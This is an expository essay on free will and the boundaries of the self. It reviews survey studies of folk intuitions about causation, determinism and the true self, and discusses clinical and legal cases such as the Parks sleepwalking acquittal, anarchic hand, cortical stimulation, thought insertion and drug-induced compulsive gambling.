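Philosophers who base freedom on responsiveness to reasons and control treat all three as matters of degree. A drunk person, for example, responds to fewer reasons than she does when sober. A judge whose sentence partly reflects the defendant's race may also be responding to how dangerous the defendant is, so the sentence is still partly guided by reasons. On this view, researchers could show that nobody has free will only by showing that people never respond to reasons or never control what they do.

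The size of an effect can be a misleading measure of how much freedom people lost. Suppose that 40 people in 100 register as organ donors when they have to opt in, and 60 when they have to opt out. The default may have changed the outcome for 20 of them and had no effect on the other 80. Whether those 20 were less free also depends on their reasons. Someone who had no view about donation was close to picking between identical stockings, but if someone objected to donation and did not notice the form, the default overrode her reasons. Mudrik and colleagues leave open how to quantify the freedom of a given decision.

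They also argue that learning about these influences can make people freer, because people can then guard against them. Next time, the voter could read the candidates' policies without looking at their photographs, though she still would not know whether the face had changed her last vote.

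## Surveys of what people count as part of a person

Suppose the voter learns that the candidate's face swayed her. She could say "I fell for a face" or "my brain tricked me", and Dennett and Harris would disagree about which description is better. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to find out which description most people favor by giving them short stories and asking who caused an action, whether it was free and whether it came from the person's real self.

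### Three ideas of the self

In *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, Knobe and Nichols start from the unease many people feel when cognitive scientists explain an action entirely by mental states and processes that cause one another. Dennett answers that these states and processes are the person, so nothing has taken control away from her. Knobe and Nichols doubt that this will fully comfort people, because people have more than one idea of what a person includes.

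According to the bodily idea, a person is everything from the skin inwards. If a falling tree breaks John's leg, it has hit John. According to the psychological idea, John consists of his memories, beliefs, wishes and other mental states, and the broken leg is a problem he has to deal with. According to the executive idea, even his mental states are outside him. Suppose John longs to be a famous guitarist but has stage fright. Both the longing and the fright are part of his situation, and John is whatever considers them and decides what to do. He is like a president who listens to advisers and can overrule them all. This is close to what agent-causal libertarians believe.

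The voter's reading of faces is part of her under the bodily idea of the self, and also under the psychological idea if unconscious mental processes count. Under the executive idea, neither her reading of faces nor her views on taxation are part of her.

Knobe and Nichols think people switch between these ideas. Someone looking out over a city might say that certain buildings are part of Microsoft. If she then studies the bricks and mortar of one building, she may find it odd that a physical object could be part of a corporation. They predict that people will likewise count more things as part of John when they "zoom out" to a whole scene than when they "zoom in" on how he came to make one movement.

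### Blinks, spasms and spilt milk

They tested this in five small studies. Participants rated statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

| Participants | Story | Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people in a New York park | John's eye blinks because he wants to signal to a friend | John caused his eye to blink | 5.5 |
| | John's eye blinks because he is startled and upset | John caused his eye to blink | 2.6 |
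| 41 philosophy students | John's hand trembles because he thought about asking for a promotion | John's thoughts caused his hand to tremble | 5.8 |
| | The same story | John caused his hand to tremble | 3.76 |
| 40 people in a New York park | A nerve disease makes John's arm twitch and knock a glass to the floor | John caused his arm to twitch | 2.0 |
| | The same story | John caused the loud noise | 4.8 |
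| 41 philosophy students | John is afraid of a bee, and his hand withdraws | John caused his hand to move | 6.10 |
| | His hand withdraws and knocks over some milk | John caused the milk to spill | 4.95 |
| | His hand trembles | John caused his hand to move | 3.95 |
| | His hand trembles and knocks over some milk | John caused the milk to spill | 5.48 |
| 43 students | All of a computer's software directs it not to move its robotic hand | It could still cause its hand to move | 2.48 |
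| | All of John's desires and thoughts are against moving his hand | John could still cause his hand to move | 4.85 |

People tended to deny that John caused the startled blink, although the psychological idea implies that he did, since being upset is a state of his mind. They accepted that John's thoughts made his hand tremble but were much less willing to say that John made it tremble. The spasm case is stranger, because people said that John caused the noise but not the twitch, even though his arm made the noise by twitching. Knobe and Nichols explain that the question about the noise made people think of the whole scene, in which the nerves in John's arm count as part of John.

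The bee study combined the two contrasts. Whether John pulled his hand away or trembled made a large difference to participants' answers when the statement was about his hand, but not when it was about the milk.

In the last study, John's hand was next to a button that would stop electric shocks to a rat. People thought he might press it even though all his desires and thoughts, conscious and unconscious, were against moving. Knobe and Nichols conclude that people imagine a self that is separate from its mental states and can ignore them.

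The samples were small, and some averages are close to the midpoint of 4. An average of 3.76 for the trembling hand could mean that people were unsure or disagreed with one another, and it hardly shows that they placed John's thoughts outside John. Knobe and Nichols also describe the bee study inconsistently, saying in one place that each student received one version and in another that each received two.

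A bigger problem is that participants might have had the same idea of John throughout but used "cause" in different ways. Saying that a man caused his arm to twitch suggests that he did something to make it twitch, whereas people often cause noises by accident. Knobe and Nichols consider a version of this explanation but say they know of no alternative to theirs that fits all the results.

The bee study seems to fit the alternative rather well. When John pulled his hand away, his rating as the cause was 6.10 for the movement but 4.95 for the spilled milk. If zooming out only adds things to John, he should have seemed at least as much the cause of the spill as of the movement. The lower rating makes sense if people noticed that he meant to move his hand but not to spill the milk.

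The result of the computer study also has a simpler explanation. A person's wishes can change from one minute to the next, and an animal's pain is a good reason for them to change. People may have thought that John could start to feel sorry for the rat but that the computer's software would not change.

### Whether determinism seems to leave the person out

Knobe and Nichols wanted to explain a result from their earlier work, which described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have French fries. Only 14% of participants said that people in this universe could be fully morally responsible. But when another group read about Bill, who lives there and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children, 72% held him fully responsible. Later researchers asked the general question in the United States, India, Hong Kong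 and Colombia, and most people in all four places said that full responsibility was impossible.

Nahmias suspects that many people misunderstand determinism as meaning that what a person thinks and wants makes no difference to what she does. This is called bypassing, because the causes of the action seem to go round the person's beliefs, desires and decisions. Determinism doesn't imply this, since her thoughts can cause her actions even if something else caused her thoughts. Dylan Murray and Nahmias argued in 2014, from a statistical analysis of survey answers, that this mistake explains why so many people seem to think determinism rules out free will.

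His survey about a brain scanner used a story like Frankfurt's. The scanner could predict Jones's vote before Jones was aware of deciding. A neuroscientist would have changed Jones's brain activity if the scan had shown that he was not going to vote for the Democrat, but never had to. Nearly 70% of participants agreed that Jones voted of his own free will and was responsible for his vote, although only a minority thought he could have chosen not to vote for the Democrat. So most participants did not think that a brain state preceding awareness of a decision made it unfree. But participants may have assumed, as in the case of Jill, that the scanner was picking up conscious thinking.

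Knobe and Nichols agree that people worry about bypassing, but they doubt that the worry is just a misunderstanding. They cite an unpublished study by Pacer, in which a story described an action resulting from a chain of mental processes, each completely causing the next. People were still reluctant to call anyone responsible. On the executive idea, a person is separate from her thoughts, so a chain of mental processes still leaves her out.

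### Conscious and unconscious causes

Unlike these studies, *Free will and consciousness* (Shepherd, 2012) varied whether the cause of an action was conscious. It found that people tend to call an action free when conscious states cause it and unfree when unconscious states do. In a later experiment, Shepherd had people read about humanoid machines that behaved exactly like human beings. They thought the machines had free will if the story described them as conscious, and lacked it if the story said they were not.

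In *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will*, Shepherd (2017) tested consciousness alongside determinism and control. Each of 456 people read one of eight versions of a story about Mr Q, who swears when he is angry and wishes he didn't. His boss makes him angry, and he will lose his job if he swears. The versions differed in whether the past and the laws of nature settled what he would do, whether the brain mechanism that controls his impulses was conscious, and whether that mechanism worked. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether he kept quiet or swore of his own free will.

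The average rating was 5.51 when Mr Q's universe was undetermined and a conscious mechanism kept him quiet, and 2.88 when his universe was determined and an unconscious mechanism failed to do so. Averaging over the other differences, an undetermined universe raised the rating by about 1.2 points, and a conscious mechanism and successful control each raised it by about 0.7. The effect of control is hard to interpret because Mr Q always behaved well when control succeeded and badly when it failed.

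In one version, set in an undetermined universe, a mechanism that Mr Q was unaware of kept him quiet. The average rating was 4.63, a little on the free side of the scale. People evidently thought that an unconscious process made him less free even when it did exactly what he wanted, but on average they did not think it made him unfree.

Shepherd also uses the results to argue against Nahmias. If people object to determinism only because they think it bypasses the conscious mind, they should stop objecting once they read that a conscious mechanism controlled what Mr Q did. Yet determinism lowered the rating even in that case, from 5.51 to 4.61. This is good evidence that bypassing is not the whole explanation, but it is not conclusive, because Shepherd did not ask participants whether they thought Mr Q's mental states had made a difference. Nahmias could also point out that 4.61 is above the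 midpoint. In a thesis that includes two experiments on the question, Carstensen sides with Shepherd and concludes that the ordinary idea of free will is incompatible with determinism.

### Whether Libet's movements count as free

Many philosophers say that flexing a wrist for no reason is a poor example of a free action. Deutschländer, Pauen and Haynes (2017), in *Probing folk-psychology*, asked whether other people agree. Deutschländer (2018), in *Alltagsintuitionen zur Willensfreiheit*, reports three surveys on the question.

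In the first, 471 people rated how free some everyday actions were, from 1 to 5. In one story, Susanne opens her flatmate's book and reads it. In some versions she knows beforehand that she wants to read it, doesn't care or doesn't want to. In others she acts without thinking of anything and realises only afterwards how she had felt all along. Across this story and a similar one about a man drinking a glass of water, people gave actions an average rating of about 4.3 when the character consciously wished to act and about 3.3 when the wish was unconscious. They rated actions against the character's wishes at about 2.8, whether the wish was conscious or not.

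Deutschländer concludes that Libet was right to look for a conscious wish just before the movement. But conscious indifference scored nearly as high, at about 3.9, so he also suggests that the absence of a wish *not* to act may be what matters to people. That would help the voter, who had no objection to her second candidate when she marked the ballot.

The second survey asked 346 people about a man who picks up a pen or signs a job contract. They rated his actions as slightly freer when he acted spontaneously than when he thought carefully first, averaging about 5.5 and 5.1 out of 7. Most philosophers would have expected the opposite. The surveys also tested whether ratings changed when the options differed or when the choice had consequences, but those effects were tiny, and a later paper by the same group describes them as being in the opposite direction.

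In the third survey, 103 people judged whether Anna freely went to brunch with her friends on Saturday. Deutschländer reports that what Anna wanted on Saturday mattered far more than what she had wanted on Monday. This counts against the claim that ordinary people care mostly about distal decisions, although one table in the thesis seems to swap the labels for the two days.

These participants may have meant something different by "free" than philosophers do. In *Responsibility Without Freedom?*, Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019) gave the pen and contract stories to 133 people and asked some of them about freedom and the rest about responsibility, on scales from 0 to 100. Careful thought by the character in the story lowered the average freedom rating from about 72 to 64 but raised the average responsibility rating from about 72 to 88. A man who grabs the nearest pen is free in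 the sense that nothing is weighing on him. If free will is the control that responsibility requires, the responsibility ratings are more relevant, and they support the philosophers who said Libet studied the wrong kind of action.

Surveys like these can correct a philosopher who is wrong about how people use a word. They can also reveal that people's ideas conflict, as the answers about Bill did. But they cannot show whether Libet's students acted freely. Even if everyone agreed that a free action needs a conscious wish just before it, only other kinds of experiment could show whether such wishes come early enough to affect the action. And if most people think an unconscious process isn't part of a person, they may have a poor reason.

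### Good impulses and the true self

One such reason might be that they dislike what the process led to. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behavior they consider morally good than in behavior they consider bad. Which behavior they considered good depended on their own values.

Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original studies with 803 Americans, up from 130 and 201 people in the originals. Participants read about people who had changed, for instance by starting or giving up heavy drinking, and said whether the change came from the person's true self (the deepest part of their being) or from a "surface self" learned from society.

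Across all the stories, participants attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, with averages of 2.7 of the four good changes they read about and 2.1 of the four bad ones. For example, about 65% attributed overcoming alcoholism to the true self, but only about 35% attributed becoming an alcoholic to it. A story about a boss showed the opposite pattern.

The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives see differently, such as becoming religious or starting to support environmental protection. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 on average and the conservative ones 4.89. Conservatives rated the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal ones 5.57. This effect was much larger than in the original study. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) also found that people in several cultures tend to see the true self as good.

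One explanation is that believing in a good true self flatters people or protects their reputations. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* includes the reply that people also believe others have a good true self, even though they gain much less from flattering strangers.

This is awkward for philosophers who test theories of ownership by asking which desires seem to be a person's own. Readers' approval of Huckleberry Finn's concern for Jim may be part of why they agree that it is truly his. Arpaly's view of Goebbels is harder to explain this way, because she argues that his moments of compassion were shallow, while someone inclined to see a good true self would say that they showed the real man.

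The voter should also be careful about whom she asks. Friends who share the second candidate's politics may tell her that she finally voted as her true self, while friends who oppose those politics may attribute her vote to the face.

### Blame for an unconscious bias

People can also excuse someone for an unconscious process without thinking that it is foreign to him. In *Do Theories of Implicit Race Bias Change Moral Judgments?*, Cameron, Payne and Knobe (2010) report two experiments, each with 92 students. A typical story described John, who decides on promotions at a company and sometimes unfairly turns down African Americans. One group read that he sincerely believes in equality but dislikes African Americans without being aware of it. Another read that he knows about the dislike and rejects it, but has difficulty controlling it. A third read only that he says he believes in equality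 but discriminates anyway.

In both experiments, students held John less responsible when he was unaware of the dislike. They did not hold him significantly less responsible when he knew about it but struggled to control it than when they were given no explanation. This is roughly what Levy's theory would recommend, though the differences between the unaware John and the struggling John were only just statistically significant.

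The second experiment also asked whether John's behavior reflected who he truly was. On a five-point scale, the averages were 3.13 when he was unaware of the dislike, 3.23 when he struggled with it and 3.07 when the story gave no explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, so there was no sign that students excused the unaware John because they thought the bias was not really his. They did think he had less control over it (an average of 3.03, compared with 3.77 for the John who struggled). They were also less angry with him, although the researchers could not tell whether this was a cause or a result of blaming him less.

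The students may have overestimated how much awareness helps with control. They thought the John who knew about his dislike had as much control as the John whose behavior was not explained, even though they had read that the first John found his dislike hard to control.

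## Sleepwalking, inserted thoughts and other clinical and legal cases

The students partly excused John, a fictional character, for a bias he didn't know about. An Ontario jury had to judge a real man, Kenneth Parks, who killed his mother-in-law and said he had been sleepwalking.

The Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R. v. Parks* (1992) describes how Parks, aged 23, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home in the early hours of 24 May 1987, while they were asleep in bed. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a nearby police station and said, "I just killed someone with my bare hands." His defence lawyer, Marlys Edwardh, writes in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism* (2004) that he had lain down on the couch to watch television and fallen asleep. She writes that he later put on his shoes and jacket and went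 out, leaving the front door open, which he never normally did.

Parks had been under strain because he had lost money betting on horses, stolen about $30,000 from his employer and lost his job when his boss found out. But his parents-in-law had stood by him, and his mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant". He was due at their house for supper that day to talk about his problems. Several of his relatives had sleep problems, including sleepwalking.

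Five doctors gave evidence for the defence, and the prosecution called no expert to contradict them. They agreed that Parks had been sleepwalking and had no mental illness. According to the evidence, while asleep he could not have formed an intention, understood what he was doing or stopped himself. The jury acquitted him of murder, the judge then acquitted him of attempted murder, and the Supreme Court upheld both acquittals.

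### What is missing in automatism

Criminal law punishes people only for what they do voluntarily, and the legal term for involuntary behavior is automatism. Lord Denning's definition, which the Canadian judges quote, covers an act "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm, and an act by someone who is not conscious of what he is doing, such as a sleepwalker. Once the accused has produced some evidence of automatism, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he acted voluntarily.

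Parks apparently lacked awareness, control and responsiveness to reasons, so his acquittal cannot show which of them matters most. Yet he must have responded to much of what was around him, since he kept a car on the road for 23 kilometres. One of the doctors said this was possible because in deep sleep the cortex is effectively in a coma, while older structures beneath it can still handle moving about. That explanation was probably too simple. In 2009 Michele Terzaghi and colleagues recorded from inside a patient's brain during a partial arousal from deep sleep, and found the motor cortex active while other parts of the frontal and parietal lobes still showed sleep waves.

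Either way, responding to a bend in the road is different from responding to reasons. If the doctors were right, Parks could not have treated anything about the people in the bed, including who they were, as a reason to stop. Levy expects this inflexibility when someone acts without consciousness.

The law also distinguishes automatism caused by a "disease of the mind", which leads to a verdict of insanity, from other automatism, which leads to a full acquittal. To tell them apart, Canadian and English courts have often asked whether the cause was internal to the accused, such as his psychological make-up, or external, such as a blow to the head. The courts treat an internal cause as a clue to whether he is likely to be violent again, rather than as a sign that the act was more his own.

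Justice La Forest found this test unhelpful for sleepwalking. Stress and lack of sleep are ordinary parts of waking life, but they may affect a sleeper more as a concussion would, so one could call them either internal or external. In *R. v. Burgess*, an English case from 1991, a man hit a friend with a video recorder, apparently in his sleep. The medical evidence treated his condition as an abnormality that might recur, and he received an insanity verdict. Spitz and Grant (1993), in *R. v. Parks*, complain that the Canadian judges failed to clarify the distinction. The distinction is in any case a poor guide to the boundary of the self, because it depends partly on the aim of protecting the public.

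### What courts ask instead of when awareness began

Nobody at the trial tried to find out when Parks first became aware of an urge to drive. In *Free will beyond confusion*, Schleim (2026) argues that courts do not need to discuss free will, let alone the timing of a decision. In German law, people are responsible from the age of 14 unless, for example, a disorder impairs their insight into right and wrong or their ability to act on it. In American law, responsibility depends on whether a criminal state of mind led to a criminal act, and whether the accused has a recognised excuse, such as duress or certain mental disorders.

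Under this approach, a brain tumour is not an excuse by itself. Experts have to assess how far it impaired the defendant's perception, thinking and control. The legal scholar Stephen Morse uses the term "psycholegal error" for the mistake of treating an act as excusable merely because something caused it. Everything people do has causes, and whether the law excuses an act depends on what kind of cause it had.

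Schleim thinks Libet-style results would threaten responsibility only if unconscious brain activity forced people to act in ways they could not consciously object to. In some experiments, people cancelled a movement after their readiness potential had begun, which is evidence against such forcing, at least for simple movements.

This describes the courts well, though "conscious control" is slightly too narrow a name for what they look for. In Schleim's example, someone spills juice on another person's favorite sweater, and he expects people to ask, among other things, whether the spiller could have avoided it by paying more attention. Courts ask the same about careless drivers, who may be guilty because of what they failed to notice. A free will sceptic can accept everything Schleim says about the law. Parks lacked capacities that most killers have, but the sceptic denies that having them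 makes anyone deserve to suffer.

### A hand that acts against its owner

Parks was unaware of what he was doing, but people can also be fully aware of what their body is doing and still be unable to stop it. In *The anarchic hand* (2005), the neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala describes taking a patient, Mrs GP, to dinner with her family. To her dismay, her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. A little later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her any more, it grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. Her right hand intervened, and in the struggle the ice cream fell to the floor.

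The usual causes of alien hand are strokes and a degenerative brain disease. *Alien Hand* (Mark, 2025) describes a patient who was shaving with one hand while the other unzipped his jacket, and another whose hand fought for the steering wheel while he drove. Della Sala and colleagues proposed the name "anarchic hand" in 1991 because these patients do not deny that the hand is theirs. Most researchers still say "alien hand", a term that others had also used for people who feel that the limb belongs to someone else.

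According to *Sense of agency in health and disease*, the movements of an anarchic hand appear to have goals and respond to things nearby, and they may even obey spoken commands. One man said his hand seemed to anticipate him, making a movement before he felt he wanted to make it.

Mrs GP's hand was her own, but she did not regard what it did as her own action. She also knew that it was taking her brother's ice cream. If awareness of what makes an act bad were sufficient for blame, she would be to blame. Levy avoids this result because he treats awareness as necessary for blame but not sufficient. She is excused because the hand kept going regardless of her reasons for stopping it.

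It is harder to say whether some other part of her was acting. One form of the disorder involves damage to the corpus callosum, the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Mark reports the common view that each half may then perceive and plan separately, though usually only the left can put its plans into words. If so, the hand might be carrying out an intention that is in some sense conscious but that the patient cannot report. The disorder is too rare for anyone to have tested this properly. Such an intention would also be awkward for Dennett, because he identifies the person with the brain, and both halves belong to it. He could answer that a person's control depends on the two halves regulating each other, which they no longer do.

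*Free Will in the Light of Neuropsychiatry* draws a much broader conclusion from alien hands and from psychotic patients who feel that something outside them controls their actions. It argues that if people have free will, it must be essentially non-conscious. But Mrs GP's other hand still did what she intended. Her case shows that a purposeful movement can happen without a conscious intention, but it is weak evidence that conscious intentions do nothing when present.

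### Intentions produced by an electrode

Surgeons can also produce an intention with no movement, the opposite of an anarchic hand. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) applied weak currents to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery, stimulating the parietal cortex in three and the premotor cortex, which is further forward, in four.

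Stimulating the right parietal cortex made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) quotes one patient who first felt a desire to lick his lips. After a stronger current he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

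Premotor stimulation had the reverse effect. Patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having moved. One man bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything.

Awareness of one's own movements seems to depend on the premotor cortex as well as the parietal cortex. In a study by Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients kept turning a handle with one hand and said "OK" as long as all was going well. In eight of nine trials in which premotor stimulation stopped the hand completely, the patients went on saying "OK". They always noticed when the hand was stopped by stimulation of an area that processes touch.

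Fornia and colleagues suggest that the premotor cortex normally compares the movement a person intends with the one that occurs. Desmurget's patients may not have noticed their movements because they had not intended any, so there was no intention to compare with the movement. Both studies were small, and Fornia's had no trials to check whether patients were answering "OK" out of habit.

The question of ownership depends on how the urges felt. All of Desmurget's parietal patients described them, without prompting, in words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to". By contrast, Yong reports that the urges Itzhak Fried produced in 1991 by stimulating the supplementary motor area felt irresistible, as if they went beyond the patient's own will. Desmurget's results show that a desire can feel like one's own even when a surgeon has just produced it with an electrode. *Free will debates* points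 out that nobody tested whether the patients could tell such an intention from one of their own, and a person who knows that doctors are stimulating his brain might well learn to.

Mistaken feelings of intention in some cases don't show that ordinary ones are mistaken too. Stimulating the visual cortex can make people see flashes of light that aren't there, but they can still see real light.

### Thoughts that seem to be someone else's

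Some people with schizophrenia say that thoughts in their minds are not theirs, an experience psychiatrists call thought insertion. In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a woman who said that the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, came into her mind when she looked out at her garden. She said he treated her mind like a screen and flashed his thoughts onto it.

In *When Self-Consciousness Breaks* (2000), G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham argue that the woman who reports inserted thoughts still knows where her mind ends. She knows that the thoughts occur in her own mind, which is why they seem like an intrusion, but she denies that she is the one thinking them. Stephens and Graham conclude that people are normally aware of a thought both as something that occurs in them and as something they do, and that thought insertion removes only the second kind of awareness.

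They explain the loss by how people make sense of themselves. A person feels that she is the author of a thought when it fits what she thinks she believes and wants. If it doesn't fit, she may not feel that she is thinking it, and if it also seems intelligent, she may conclude that somebody else is thinking it. Philosophers call this a narrator account, because the feeling of authorship depends on the story a person tells about herself. *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior* (2007) discusses both narrator and comparator accounts, the latter being closer to Fornia's proposal. In comparator accounts, the brain predicts the results of its own commands, and what it did not predict feels foreign.

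The distinction gives "own" two meanings that are easy to confuse. Harris wanted coffee and could not say why, so he was the subject of the wish without feeling like its author. But he never thought the wish was somebody else's. Mellor's patient lacks something that Harris still has, so losing ownership of a wish must involve more than not knowing where it came from.

One objection is that many thoughts fit badly with how people see themselves and still don't seem inserted. A gentle man on a railway platform may suddenly think of pushing a stranger onto the track, and the thought horrifies him because he takes it to be his. Stephens and Graham can reply that the thought strikes him as senseless, and that only a thought with an apparent purpose suggests another thinker. That helps with his case, but it doesn't explain why a dull thought that would suit the patient can also seem to come from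 someone else. The objection weakens their explanation more than their distinction, which needs only the patient's report that a thought can be in her mind without her thinking it.

### Gambling that starts with a prescription

Drugs called dopamine agonists relieve the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine, a chemical that the disease depletes. Dopamine also affects how strongly rewards attract people. In 2005 Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described 11 patients who had recently become compulsive gamblers. All were taking one of these drugs, and seven had begun gambling compulsively within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose.

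Daniel Weintraub and colleagues later surveyed 3,090 patients. Of those taking dopamine agonists, 17.1% had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 6.9% of the others. The survey alone could not prove that the drugs caused these problems, but the gambling often ends when patients stop taking them.

A retired accountant who has never cared for betting might start spending his evenings at slot machines, and hiding the losses from his wife, a few weeks after his doctor raises the dose of his medicine. He would be awake and know what he was doing, unlike Parks, and would move his hand because he wanted to, unlike Mrs GP. If the desire faded after he changed his medicine, he might say that it was never really him.

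At the time, he might hate the desire, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, or he might decide that he had been too cautious all his life and was finally having fun. The drug could have produced that new opinion along with the desire, so Frankfurt's theory has the same problem here as with the technician who altered a driver's brain. People also tend to see good changes as part of a person's true self and bad ones as outside it. Some patients take up painting on the same drugs, and their families may be much more willing to say that the medicine brought out who they were.

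The accounts of ownership and the consciousness requirement give different verdicts on these cases.

| Case | Does the person endorse what moves him or her? | Does it express the whole self? | Is the person aware of what makes the act good or bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks's attack | No sign of it | No sign of it; he was on good terms with both victims | No |
| Mrs GP's hand | No, she begged it to stop | Probably not | Yes |
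| The electrode's urge to lick one's lips | Perhaps; it felt like a desire of his own | No, the current caused it | Yes, though nothing moral is at stake |
| An inserted thought | No | Unclear; it could reflect a real fear or wish | She is aware of the thought, but has not acted on it |
| Gambling he hates | No | Hardly; it conflicts with lifelong caution | Yes |
| Gambling he enjoys | Yes | Slightly at first, and more if the change lasts | Yes |

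The whole-self verdict on Parks depends on how he felt about his victims. If he had hated his father-in-law for years and often wished him dead, Arpaly and Schroeder might see the attack as partly an expression of who he was, and Freud would certainly have counted the wish as his. But even if the hatred was his own, it would not make him responsible for what he did asleep. He would have been no better able to stop, and one of the doctors testified that nobody can make a plan while awake and ensure that they carry it out asleep.

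In the table, the answers for the accountant who enjoys gambling are those we would expect for someone who gambles freely, except that the answer about the whole self is doubtful. To decide whether to blame him for the missing savings, his wife would need to find out how well he could still respond to reasons. If he would have left the machine when he saw her come in, he had some control, though perhaps less than before he took the drug. What he did once he understood the cause would also matter. A patient who knows about this side effect, but tells his doctor that everything is fine because he doesn't want to give up the slot machines, is making a choice that he could discuss with his wife at home in the morning, away from the machines.
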